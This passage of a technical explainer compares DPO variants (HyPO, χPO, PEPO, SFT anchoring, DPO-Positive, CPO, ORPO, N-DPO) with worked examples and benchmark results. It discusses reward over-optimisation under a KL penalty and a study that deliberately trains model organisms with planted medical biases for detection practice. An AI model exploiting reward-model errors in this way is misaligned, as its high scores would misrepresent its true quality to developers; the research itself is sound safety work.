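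They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only its last four layers. DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The penalty helped less with mathematics: accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74.9% to 73.6% with DPO and to 73.8% with HyPO.

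In a five-epoch run on the summarisation task, HyPO's KL stayed well below DPO's, as expected with a KL penalty. The comparison measured only KL, so it doesn't show whether HyPO also prevents the fall in win rate often seen in long DPO runs.

### Reweighting the pairs instead of sampling

Nguyen and colleagues try to get the benefit of fresh samples from the fixed dataset. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another, by weighting each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. They multiply the loss for each pair by

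w = (π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) × (π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))

If the reference model generated the pairs, on average this weighted training matches DPO on fresh pairs from the current policy. The squared term in the loss then acts as a true reverse KL penalty, even when the policy has moved far from the reference model.

In the three-answer example, w is 0.025 for P1 and 0.42 for P2, so training on the pair almost stops as a policy approaches P1. The update has to treat w as a constant, as Nguyen and colleagues do in their theorem. Otherwise the policy could lower the weighted loss by making both answers unlikely.

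The weights vary widely for long answers. If every token in a 300-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the answer becomes about 20 times as likely. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap w, and in their tests the best cap was about 2.7. A much higher cap lets a few pairs dominate each update.

With Llama-3.2-3B on the summarisation task at β = 0.01, ordinary DPO peaked early and declined, while the weighted version kept improving or levelled off over two epochs, settling at a reverse KL of about 30. At β = 0.1, the weighted version moved further from the reference model than the other methods did and reached a higher win rate, so the weighting doesn't simply hold the model closer to the reference. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 judged its answers better than the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 (6.3% against 5.8%) and MT-Bench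 (5.44 against 5.39) were small.

Reweighting cannot give influence to an answer that is not in the dataset. The theorem requires the policy and the reference model to be able to produce the same answers, which is technically true of any two language models. But an answer with a reference probability of one in a billion will be missing from any realistic dataset, even if the policy now produces it half the time. Nguyen and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the pairs lose influence as the policy leaves the region they cover. The average ratio π/π₀ on the training answers fell during their runs, so fewer and fewer pairs affected the weights. The method works partly as automatic early stopping, and like early stopping it doesn't pull a policy back.

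### Does a KL penalty explain what DPO preserves?

DPO sometimes damages a model's existing knowledge less than SFT does, and an obvious explanation is the KL penalty in DPO's derivation. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested this explanation by adding a KL penalty to SFT. They were giving models known flaws for other researchers to practise detecting. Each version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned a bias in answering medical questions, such as choosing rheumatoid arthritis whenever the patient was a woman.

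The penalty was the token-level reverse KL on the training answers, with a weight of 0.1. The table shows accuracy on unrelated medical questions as a fraction of the original model's accuracy, averaged over the runs that successfully learned the bias:

| Bias | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Race | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

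The penalty made almost no difference to medical knowledge, and Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO's advantage is not simply a KL effect. Each SFT average comes from at most three successful runs, and some come from only one. The DPO runs also included a term that raised the likelihood of the chosen answers, so they did not test plain DPO.

The design also made the KL penalty unlikely to help. The training answers consisted only of the selected option, so the penalty covered very few tokens, and those were the tokens that SFT was trying to change. In the tests, the models reasoned step by step before answering, and the penalty had never covered that reasoning text. The experiment is good evidence against relying on token-level KL over short dataset answers, but much weaker evidence about a penalty on fresh samples.

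### When a small KL allows large errors

Even an exact reverse KL penalty can be too weak, because it grows only with the logarithm of π/π₀. For example, a policy might give one particular answer 10% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference model. If its reverse KL is 1, which most developers would consider low, the reference model gives that answer fewer than two times in a million, and the policy has made it about 57,000 times as likely. If the reward for that answer is wrong, a tenth of the policy's outputs will be wrong too.

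Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove an extreme version of this for RLHF with a separate reward model. They write the reward model's score as the true quality of an answer plus an error. If the scores of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

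The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and give answers that score above it a total probability of 10/t, which raises the average score by roughly 10 or more. The table shows the KL this costs for a heavy tail, where the chance of a score above t is t⁻³, and for a light one, where it is e⁻ᵗ:

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
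| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain in score requires less KL divergence as the policy concentrates on rarer and more extreme answers, whereas with a light tail it requires about the same amount. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, a policy's score can therefore grow without limit while its KL divergence from the reference model approaches zero and its true quality becomes no better than the reference model's.

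The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. One of these, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts generated by Llama-7B-chat. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by limiting the range of the reward.

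DPO's implicit reward cannot have a heavy upper tail under the reference model. The ratio π/π₀ averages 1 over the reference model's answers, so at most one answer in k can have a ratio above k. The implicit reward therefore exceeds t with probability at most e^(−t/β).

Light tails alone are not enough to prevent over-optimisation, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty works well when errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality, but real errors are probably not independent. In their example, the reward model makes random errors on mediocre answers but scores very good and very bad ones perfectly. The highest-scoring answers are then mostly mediocre ones that the model overrated by chance.

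### Concentrability

A better penalty would grow in line with the error that a policy can exploit. For any policy π, define its concentrability as

C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

where the average is over the policy's own answers. It equals 1 for the reference model and 1/p for a policy that always gives an answer with reference probability p. For P1 it is 2.4 and for P2 it is 1.6. For the policy above with a reverse KL of 1, it is about 5,700.

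Concentrability limits how badly a learned reward can mislead a policy. If the reward's root-mean-square error is e on the reference model's answers, its average error on the policy's answers is at most e√C(π). With e = 0.1, the limit is 0.13 for P2 but 7.5 for the policy with C = 5,700. (This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.)

The term also describes how much data a training method needs. A method has a single-policy guarantee if the data it needs to match a given policy depends only on that policy's concentrability. Such a method will do about as well as any policy whose answers are common in the data. An all-policy guarantee depends on the largest C(π) among all the policies that training could produce, so one policy that always gives an extremely rare answer makes the guarantee useless. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*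 that DPO has only an all-policy guarantee.

### χPO: a stronger penalty inside the loss

Huang and colleagues build a penalty on concentrability into the DPO loss. C(π) equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared (χ²) divergence between the policy and the reference model, which averages ½(z − 1)² over the reference model's answers, with z = π/π₀. They add this divergence to reverse KL and repeat DPO's derivation. Each penalty contributes its derivative with respect to z to the implicit reward. Reverse KL contributes log z and χ² contributes z, apart from constants that cancel. The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing log z with

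φ(z) = z + log z

Without the KL term, the best policy could give some answers zero probability, and the formula for the implicit reward would no longer hold.

In DPO, the best policy can make an answer up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as before, where R is now the largest possible reward and the smallest is 0. In χPO, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 for DPO and 11 for χPO.

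Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a prompt that has four answers and a dataset of n pairs. The reference model gives a₀, a decent answer worth 0.5, half the time. It gives a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, so even in a large dataset there is about a 13% chance that neither appears. One of them is worth 1 and the other 0, and when neither appears, the learner cannot tell which. The fourth answer is worth 0. Suppose the learner wrongly concludes that a₂ is the best answer. For n = 100 and β = 0.1, the policies that DPO and χPO derive from this same mistaken reward are:

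| | a₀ (worth 0.5) | a₂ (worth 0, believed to be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% |
| DPO | 40% | 60% |
| χPO | 93% | 3% |

DPO also lowers the probability of a₀, although a₀ is the best answer in the data. A higher β helps, but no value of β raises that probability above about 83%, because a β high enough to suppress a₂ also keeps the policy close to the reference model.

χPO's guarantee is of the single-policy kind. Let J be a policy's true average reward and π′ any policy to compare with. With a well-chosen β, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π satisfies

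J(π′) − J(π) ≤ constant × V e^(2R) × √(C(π′) log(|Π|/δ)/n)

where |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce and V limits how far apart the implicit rewards of two answers can be. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many pairs. The numbers themselves are too loose to use for planning, since e^(2R) is already 22,000 at R = 5. The best β also depends on C(π′), which developers don't know. A β chosen without it gives a weaker guarantee, proportional to C(π′) rather than its square root.

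Unlike DPO, χPO gives P1 and P2 different losses using only the answers in the pair. P1 halves the chosen answer's probability (z = 0.5) and cuts the rejected one's to a twentieth (z = 0.05), so its margin is φ(0.5) − φ(0.05) = 2.8. P2's margin is φ(2.06) − φ(0.205) = 4.2. At β = 0.1 the loss is 0.57 for P1 and 0.51 for P2.

This preference for raising the chosen answer is limited. P3's margin under χPO is 9.5, about the same as under DPO, so χPO still gives P3 a lower loss than P2. The margins are similar because z is negligible once an answer has become very unlikely, which leaves only log z. The derivative of φ with respect to log z is 1 + z, so the push on an answer starts at twice DPO's and falls to DPO's level as the answer loses probability. For a long answer whose log-probability has dropped by 10, the two methods are practically identical. Huang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't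 rule this out, because it assumes enough comparisons to determine the reward differences, and here there is only one label.

The extra term matters more when the chosen answer is gaining probability. At β = 0.1, raising the scaled margin to 3 through the chosen answer alone requires its probability to increase 28-fold in χPO and 10-trillion-fold in DPO. In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation runs at β = 0.01, χPO was the only previously proposed remedy that avoided over-optimisation.

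### PEPO: when another model wrote the answers

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the answers in the dataset. Often it didn't. Some of UltraFeedback's answers, for example, come from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. An answer can then be common under the reference model but absent from the data, and χPO would wrongly treat its reward as reliable. Some analyses of adding an SFT loss to DPO depend on a similar assumption.

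Barla and colleagues drop this assumption by treating disagreement between models as a sign that the reward is unreliable. Their method, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), splits the dataset into L equal parts and trains a separate LoRA adapter on each. To answer a prompt, it puts the L models on the same scale, takes the lowest probability any of them gives each possible answer, and rescales these minimums to sum to one.

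Suppose two models each give a good answer B a probability of 0.30. One gives C 0.68 and D 0.02, while the other gives C 0.02 and D 0.68. The minimums for B, C and D are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.02. Rescaled to sum to 1, they make PEPO give B 88% of the time, although each model favours a different answer. Taking the minimum suits DPO because the 2024 scaling study found that repeated runs moved probability to different answers outside the data. It offers no protection if every model has the same flaw, such as favouring longer answers.

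PEPO also makes each model less confident about pairs with few labels. The theoretical version in effect adds two imaginary losses to the chosen answer's record, so 8 wins out of 10 count as 8 out of 12. In practice, Barla and colleagues set the size of this correction by hand and found it made little difference.

They prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO that doesn't require knowing where the answers came from. But the proof treats every possible answer as a separate item, and the data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers, which is enormous for text. For answers of a hundred tokens, the proof would also require more than 7,000 models, whereas the experiments used two or three. The theory therefore explains the idea behind PEPO but gives no guarantee for language models. χPO's guarantee extends to models that share what they learn between answers, and Barla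 and colleagues describe combining the two advantages as an open problem.

The experiments are more encouraging. In the UltraFeedback runs where DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped, PEPO's rose and stayed high when it used three models for Llama-3.1-8B and two for the 7B models. At its best epoch, PEPO beat the SFT model in 76.1% of comparisons for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral-7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. For the 7B models, splitting the data further made the results worse because each model had fewer pairs to learn from.

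PEPO's main drawback comes after training, when every answer requires running all L models. Sampling exactly from the combined distribution means drawing an answer from one model and accepting it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree. In the example with B, C and D, this takes about three attempts per answer. Barla and colleagues mostly used a faster approximation that combines the models token by token, but its win rates were somewhat lower. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so developers can't use its result as the starting point for further training.

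## Adding a supervised loss on preferred answers

SFT anchoring rewards the policy directly for making the chosen answers likely, at almost no extra cost. It adds the chosen answer's negative log-likelihood to the DPO loss, with a weight α:

−log σ(βΔ) − α log π(y⁺|x)

In the three-answer example, the supervised loss −log π(y⁺|x) is 1.90 for P1 and 0.48 for P2, so any positive α makes P2 the better of the two. P3 gives the chosen answer only 1% of the time, so its supervised loss is 4.61, and its total loss exceeds P2's once α is above about 0.06.

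The supervised term does not keep the policy close to the reference model. The policy that minimises the combined loss always gives B and has a reverse KL of 1.20, compared with 0.68 for P1. It never gives C, even if C is as good as B. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes the term as a forward KL divergence from the distribution of chosen answers to the policy. The term therefore anchors the policy to the dataset, and it works better when the chosen answers are better.

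The example also overstates how much the supervised term controls. In the example, B can take most of the probability, which leaves little for C. But a single long text is so improbable that a policy can make it a million times as likely and still write something else almost every time. The supervised term influences those other texts only because the same weights produce them.

### A push that does not fade

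Write w for βσ(−βΔ), the strength of DPO's push on a pair. The gradient of the combined loss is

−(w + α)∇log π(y⁺|x) + w∇log π(y⁻|x)

At β = 0.1, DPO's weight on the chosen answer's gradient, w, starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.005 by a margin of 30, while the supervised loss's weight, α, stays constant. With α = 1, the supervised gradient on the chosen answer is 20 times DPO's at the start and about 200 times at a margin of 30. It weakens only when the model becomes nearly certain of each token in the answer, because ∇log π then shrinks. Over several epochs, the model can therefore memorise the chosen answers.

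The gradient also shows when the term prevents likelihood displacement. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. In plain gradient descent on a single pair, a small step lowers the chosen answer's log-probability if

g⁺ · g⁻ > (1 + α/w) × |g⁺|²

With α = 0, the chosen answer loses probability whenever the two gradients are similar enough and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. With α = 0.005 and β = 0.1, the factor 1 + α/w rises from 1.1 at the start to 2 at a margin of about 29, so a small α protects the chosen answer mostly late in training. With α = 1, the factor is 21 from the first step, and the chosen answer almost always gains probability.

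Cho and colleagues illustrate the choice of α by plotting the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the loss still behaves much like DPO's and is low wherever the rejected answer is very unlikely. At α = 1 it also favours raising the chosen answer's probability, and at α = 10 it pulls the policy far from the reference model. They conclude that if α is large enough to correct DPO fully, the supervised term also dominates the DPO term. However, their plots treat an answer as a single event with a sizeable probability, so the values of α don't carry over to long texts.

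### The supervised term as a defence against a bad reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the combined loss from a game. The developer picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent then picks the reward function that makes this policy look worst, while paying a price for any reward that fits the preference data badly. The developer solves

max over π, min over r of: ρ E[r(x,y) − r(x,y′) − β KL(π‖π₀)] + L(r)

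where y is an answer from the policy, y′ is an answer from a fixed baseline policy, ρ is a weight and L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward r on the dataset.

In the three-answer example, no comparison involves C, so the opponent can give C a very low reward without fitting the data any worse. P1 does badly because it gives C 83% of the time. Lowering B's reward relative to A's would contradict the label, so the opponent would be penalised for it. The best policy therefore relies on answers that the data supports.

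The baseline is necessary because the data only shows differences between rewards. Without a baseline, the opponent could lower every answer's reward by the same amount and leave L(r) unchanged. The baseline also gives the developer a safe option, since a policy that copies it has an expected reward difference of zero whatever the opponent does. Departing from the baseline helps only where the data shows that another answer is better.

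Four steps turn this game into DPO with a supervised loss:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the opponent picks the reward first and the developer responds. A minimax theorem permits this under certain conditions on the set of possible rewards.
2. For a fixed reward, the developer's problem is the ordinary RLHF objective, whose highest value is β log Z(x).
3. What remains is to minimise ρ E[−r(x,y′) + β log Z(x)] + L(r) over rewards.
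4. Substitute r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z, as in DPO's own derivation. The two log Z terms cancel in the first part, which becomes −ρβ E[log π(y′|x)] plus a constant, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

The result is the DPO loss plus ρβ times a supervised loss on answers from the baseline policy, so α = ρβ. If the baseline is the distribution of chosen answers, the combined loss is exactly SFT anchoring. If it is the reference model, the extra term is, up to a constant, the forward KL penalty on the reference model's own samples. Either choice is consistent with the theory, as long as the dataset covers the baseline's answers well.

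Liu and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, the trained policy's shortfall against any policy that the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs. Both ρ and β must shrink at the same rate, so the weight α in the theorem is proportional to 1/n. The guarantee has enormous constants, as such guarantees usually do. It also assumes that the developer finds the exact optimum and that the set of possible rewards is close to convex, which holds for linear reward models but is doubtful for the rewards that a neural network can represent. The derivation gives a good reason for the form of the loss but little help in choosing α.

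They used a small weight, ρ = 0.005, so α was at most 0.005. They trained two 7B models, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, using the same settings for DPO and the combined loss. With the supervised term, the chosen answers kept a notably higher log-probability. GPT-4 preferred the combined loss's answers to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model, but with 150 prompts each, neither result is clearly different from 50%. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for Mistral and barely changed for Gemma (15.4% to 15.5%). MT-Bench scores rose by 0.1 and 0.2 points. They selected ρ by validation loss, which is a poor guide to quality in DPO, so a different weight might have done better.

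### Length-normalised likelihood in reasoning

The strongest evidence for the supervised term comes from mathematics. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, divide the log-likelihood by the answer's length:

−log σ(βΔ) − α log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺|

where |y⁺| is the number of tokens. Every answer then has the same total weight, whereas the unnormalised term gives long answers more. They used α = 1 and β = 0.1. For a 200-token solution, this is equivalent to an unnormalised α of 0.005, a tenth of DPO's starting push.

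They began with Llama-2-70B-Chat and sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem. Solutions with the right final answer became chosen answers and those with a wrong one became rejected answers, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They used similar procedures for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows test accuracy after one round of training:

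| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on chosen answers | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on chosen answers, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with supervised term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, the combined loss did much better than SFT or DPO alone. SFT alone raised the log-probabilities of wrong solutions almost as much as those of correct ones, because the two share most of their wording. DPO alone lowered both. The combined loss raised the log-probabilities of correct solutions and lowered those of wrong ones. On MATH, most of the gain came from SFT, which on its own scored within a point of the combined loss.

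Running SFT before DPO made the chosen answers' log-probability fall more steeply during DPO and gave lower final accuracy on GSM8K and MATH than DPO alone, so it was not a substitute for the supervised term. With the supervised term in the loss, accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1% whether or not SFT came first.

Pang and colleagues then repeated the procedure, each time sampling new solutions from the latest model and using that model as the reference. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy only to 74.8%, so fresh samples helped more than extra pairs from the old model.

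Liu and colleagues also tried a length-normalised term, with α = 0.2, on their Gemma model. GSM8K accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% before preference training. Accuracy on the easier ARC questions was 3.4 points higher than with DPO, but scores on the harder ones and on a basic programming test hardly changed.

### DPO-Positive: penalising only a fall

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets the supervised term as coming from a constrained problem, in which the DPO loss is minimised while the chosen answers' average negative log-likelihood stays below some limit. The term's weight, α, is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. In a real constrained problem, the multiplier drops to zero when the negative log-likelihood is below the limit, but a fixed α continues to penalise it.

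DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, is closer to a constraint. It subtracts a penalty from the margin only if the chosen answer has become less likely than under the reference model:

−log σ(β[Δ − λ max(0, log(π₀(y⁺|x)/π(y⁺|x)))])

Pal and colleagues used values of λ from 5 to 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024). At λ = 5 and β = 0.1, the loss is 0.75 for P1, 0.58 for P2 and 1.14 for P3, so P2 now has the lowest loss. When the chosen answer's probability is below its reference value, the gradient on its log-probability is 1 + λ times as large as the gradient on the rejected answer's. When it is above that value, the loss is identical to DPO's.

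DPO-Positive thus protects the chosen answer from losing probability but doesn't require it to gain any. For example, suppose a policy P4 leaves B at 0.30, cuts A to one in a million and gives C the remaining 0.70. It incurs no penalty, and its loss of 0.24 is well below P2's. If C is gibberish, 70% of P4's answers are gibberish. Cho and colleagues object more generally that the loss can still approach its lowest value as the rejected answer's probability falls towards zero. With the ordinary supervised term, P2 has a lower loss than P4 only if α is above about 0.47.

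Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer in the margin with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. With equal weights, this average cannot fall below half the reference probability, so suppressing the rejected answer can add at most log 2, or 0.69, to the margin. Any further gain must come from the chosen answer. The new margin is −0.05 for P1 and 1.23 for P2.

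Therefore, if a policy's loss on a pair is no higher than the reference model's, the policy must give the chosen answer at least half the probability that the reference model does. This lower bound is guaranteed only when training on one pair, because with a whole dataset the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

(Another method with the abbreviation DPOP, from *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), leaves the DPO loss alone and adds a penalty on the likelihood of a generated answer.)

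### Doing without the reference model

Two methods from 2024 combine a supervised loss with a preference loss that has no reference model, which saves memory. Xu and colleagues designed contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) for machine translation. Its loss is

−log σ(β log π(y⁺|x) − β log π(y⁻|x)) − log π(y⁺|x)

The preference part of CPO's loss is DPO's loss with a reference model that assigns every answer the same probability. In DPO, every pair starts with a margin of zero. In CPO, the margin starts at the model's existing log-probability gap between the two answers, so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In the earlier example, the rejected answer starts with a log-probability 40 higher than the chosen one's. At β = 0.1, DPO's push has almost gone by the time the two answers are equally likely, while CPO's is still about half its starting strength. A long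 rejected answer usually has a much lower log-probability than a short chosen one before training begins, so CPO barely trains on such pairs.

Hong, Lee and Thorne's odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) starts from the supervised loss and adds a weighted preference term:

−log π(y⁺|x) − λ log σ(log(odds(y⁺)/odds(y⁻))), where odds(y) = p/(1 − p)

and p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Developers can apply it to a base model and skip the separate SFT stage. Unlike DPO's loss, the odds-ratio term distinguishes P1 from P2 even without the supervised part. If A and B are single tokens, the term is 0.11 for P1 and 0.05 for P2 before weighting. The two policies have almost the same ratio of probabilities, but p/(1 − p) grows faster than p, so raising the chosen answer counts for more.

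Neither loss measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The supervised term is the only anchor, so low-quality preferred answers could do more harm than in DPO.

### N-DPO: conserving the pair's total

Im and colleagues object that a supervised term raises the chosen answer regardless of what this takes away from other good answers. Their alternative, N-DPO, penalises any change in the combined probability of the two answers:

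λ (log[(p(y⁺) + p(y⁻)) / (p₀(y⁺) + p₀(y⁻))])²

where p is again the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and p₀ is the same quantity under the reference model. If A and B are single tokens, the penalty before weighting is 2.0 for P1, 0.72 for P4 and zero for P2, which keeps the total at 0.70. A policy that always gives B has a penalty of 0.13, whereas the supervised loss would be at its minimum. With the total fixed, the margin can grow only if probability moves from the rejected answer to the chosen one.

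The name "total probability" is misleading for long answers, because the sum of two geometric means can exceed one and does not measure the share of the policy's answers that the pair makes up. In practice, the penalty holds the typical token probability steady. Im and colleagues chose this version because tiny changes to a long answer's tokens change its true probability enormously. They also normalised the log ratios in the DPO part by length.

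They trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch with each method. The chat columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in per cent, and the skills columns show the average change in points on seven multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| | Mistral-7B: chat | skills | Llama-3.1-8B: chat | skills | OLMo-7B: chat | skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.17 | 0 | 18.84 | 0 | 4.50 | 0 |
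| DPO | 23.66 | −2.80 | 21.72 | −3.25 | 8.96 | −1.58 |
| DPO with supervised term | 20.11 | +3.88 | 4.12 | +0.53 | 2.69 | −4.89 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.22 | +0.81 | 15.92 | +1.38 | 4.42 | +1.28 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 | −0.98 | 24.97 | +3.04 | 9.88 | +0.72 |
| SimPO | 26.34 | −3.27 | 26.74 | +1.14 | 5.15 | −0.73 |
| SimPO with the N-DPO penalty | 26.05 | −3.41 | 25.54 | +3.69 | 8.70 | −4.81 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. The supervised term preserved skills better than DPO for Mistral and Llama but made chat worse than DPO for every model. For Llama and OLMo, chat was also much worse than with no preference training. DPO-Positive was the safest for skills, improving them for every model, but any improvement in chat was negligible. Adding the N-DPO penalty to SimPO raised OLMo's chat score but greatly reduced its skills, and had small effects on chat for the other two models.

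The Llama result of 4.12 needs caution because the version that was tested may not have been the best one available. Im and colleagues selected settings by AlpacaEval 1, an older version of the benchmark with a weaker opponent. One of their tables gives the Llama model with the supervised term a score of 76.43 on AlpacaEval 1, while another gives it 93.52, which would be the best score of any method. They also don't report the weight α, the most important setting for this method.

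N-DPO had some advantages in the comparison too. The listed ranges allow 45 combinations of settings for N-DPO and nine for DPO, and the two versions of AlpacaEval share their prompts, so more tuning probably helped on the test itself. Length normalisation may also explain much of the lead over DPO. In a separate comparison on Llama, normalised DPO scored 28.50 without the penalty and 29.41 with it. For Mistral the penalty added 1.9 points and for OLMo 0.7. (These N-DPO scores differ from those in the main comparison, so only the differences within each pair are informative.)

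### Why the term helps reasoning and can hurt chat

Pang and colleagues raised the GSM8K score by 11 points by adding a supervised term, but in Im and colleagues' experiment such a term lowered Llama's chat score by more than 17 points relative to DPO. The experiments differed in who wrote the chosen answers, in what counted as a good answer, and probably in the weight given to the supervised term.

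In the reasoning experiments, almost all the chosen answers came from the model itself and had a correct final answer, so imitating them made the model do more often what it could already do well. UltraFeedback's chosen answers come from other models, some of them weaker than Llama-3.1-8B. A chosen answer is only the better of a pair, and if both are mediocre, it can be worse than what Llama would have written. DPO can still learn from comparing the two, but the supervised term trains the model to copy the mediocre answer. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when other models wrote the answers.

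Answer quality does not explain everything, because OLMo was a weak model with much to gain from imitating UltraFeedback, and its chat score still fell. Liu and colleagues also used UltraFeedback for their Mistral model, but they gave the supervised loss a small weight and saw a modest improvement. If answers average 200 tokens, the equivalent α for an unnormalised loss is about 0.005 for Pang and colleagues, at most 0.005 for Liu and colleagues' chat models and 0.001 for their mathematics model. An unnormalised α of 1, which Cho and colleagues call common, is 200 times the largest of these.

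A further result suggests that the supervised term dominated Im and colleagues' Llama run. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, that model's implicit reward ranked the chosen answer higher only 37.7% of the time, compared with 74.7% for DPO and 50% for guessing. In most pairs, training raised the rejected answer's token probabilities more than the chosen answer's. A working preference loss should prevent this, whereas SFT often raises the probabilities of both answers, as Pang and colleagues observed. The Mistral model ranked the chosen answer higher 53.2% of the time, which is close to guessing.

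Concentrating probability on correct solutions does little harm in mathematics, but in chat the supervised term takes probability from every good answer except the one in the dataset. A fall in the chosen answer's likelihood is also less worrying in chat. *AIPO* (2024), a study of repeated rounds of preference training, found that chat performance improved while the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely. Its final method still includes a length-normalised supervised term, however. The skills benchmarks are multiple-choice and don't test how well a model writes, so they can fail to detect damage to chat.

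A sensible starting point is a length-normalised supervised loss with weight α no higher than 1, applied to chosen answers that the developer would be happy for the model to produce. If ranking accuracy on held-out pairs drifts towards 50%, α is probably too high.

### Anchoring or removing similar pairs

Developers can add a supervised term to counteract the harm that near-identical pairs do, or they can remove those pairs. Razin and colleagues compared the two approaches in their refusal experiment. They filtered the pairs by CHES score, and separately added a supervised term to DPO on the full dataset. They also ran DPO on "gold" answers, which came from a varied set of models and had human labels.

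The supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate considerably more. The table shows the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability on the training data:

| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on gold answers | +54.6 | +24.9 |

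The filtered models refused more often, even though Gemma's chosen answers lost nearly as much log-probability as under plain DPO. Most of the pairs left after filtering probably contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer, so the lost probability could go to other refusals. The supervised term raised the likelihood of the chosen answers as intended, but this was less useful than filtering the pairs. The log-probabilities followed the same pattern when IPO replaced DPO.

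Some of the chosen answers were unsafe, which may have limited the benefit of the supervised term. When both answers in a pair complied with the request, the term trained the model to comply. Filtering tends to remove these pairs, because two compliant answers are usually similar.

Filtering requires only one pass of the model over the dataset to compute scores, but it discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusals fell again when more than 15% were kept. Datasets with fewer near-ties may need much lighter filtering. A small supervised term is more practical when filtering would remove most of what the model needs to learn.

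## Averaging the tuned weights with the supervised ones

Model merging leaves DPO training as it is and changes the finished weights. In the simplest version, a developer takes the SFT model and the DPO model trained from it and computes, for every weight in the network,

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_SFT + λθ_DPO

λ = 0 gives the SFT model, λ = 1 gives the DPO model, and λ = 0.5 gives the point halfway between them. The merged model has the same size and speed as the two original models.

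Trying another λ takes one weighted sum and no training, so a developer can compare ten values after a single DPO run, whereas ten values of β would take ten runs. If DPO trained a LoRA adapter on top of the SFT model, merging means multiplying the adapter's contribution by λ.

### When averaging works, and what it does to P1

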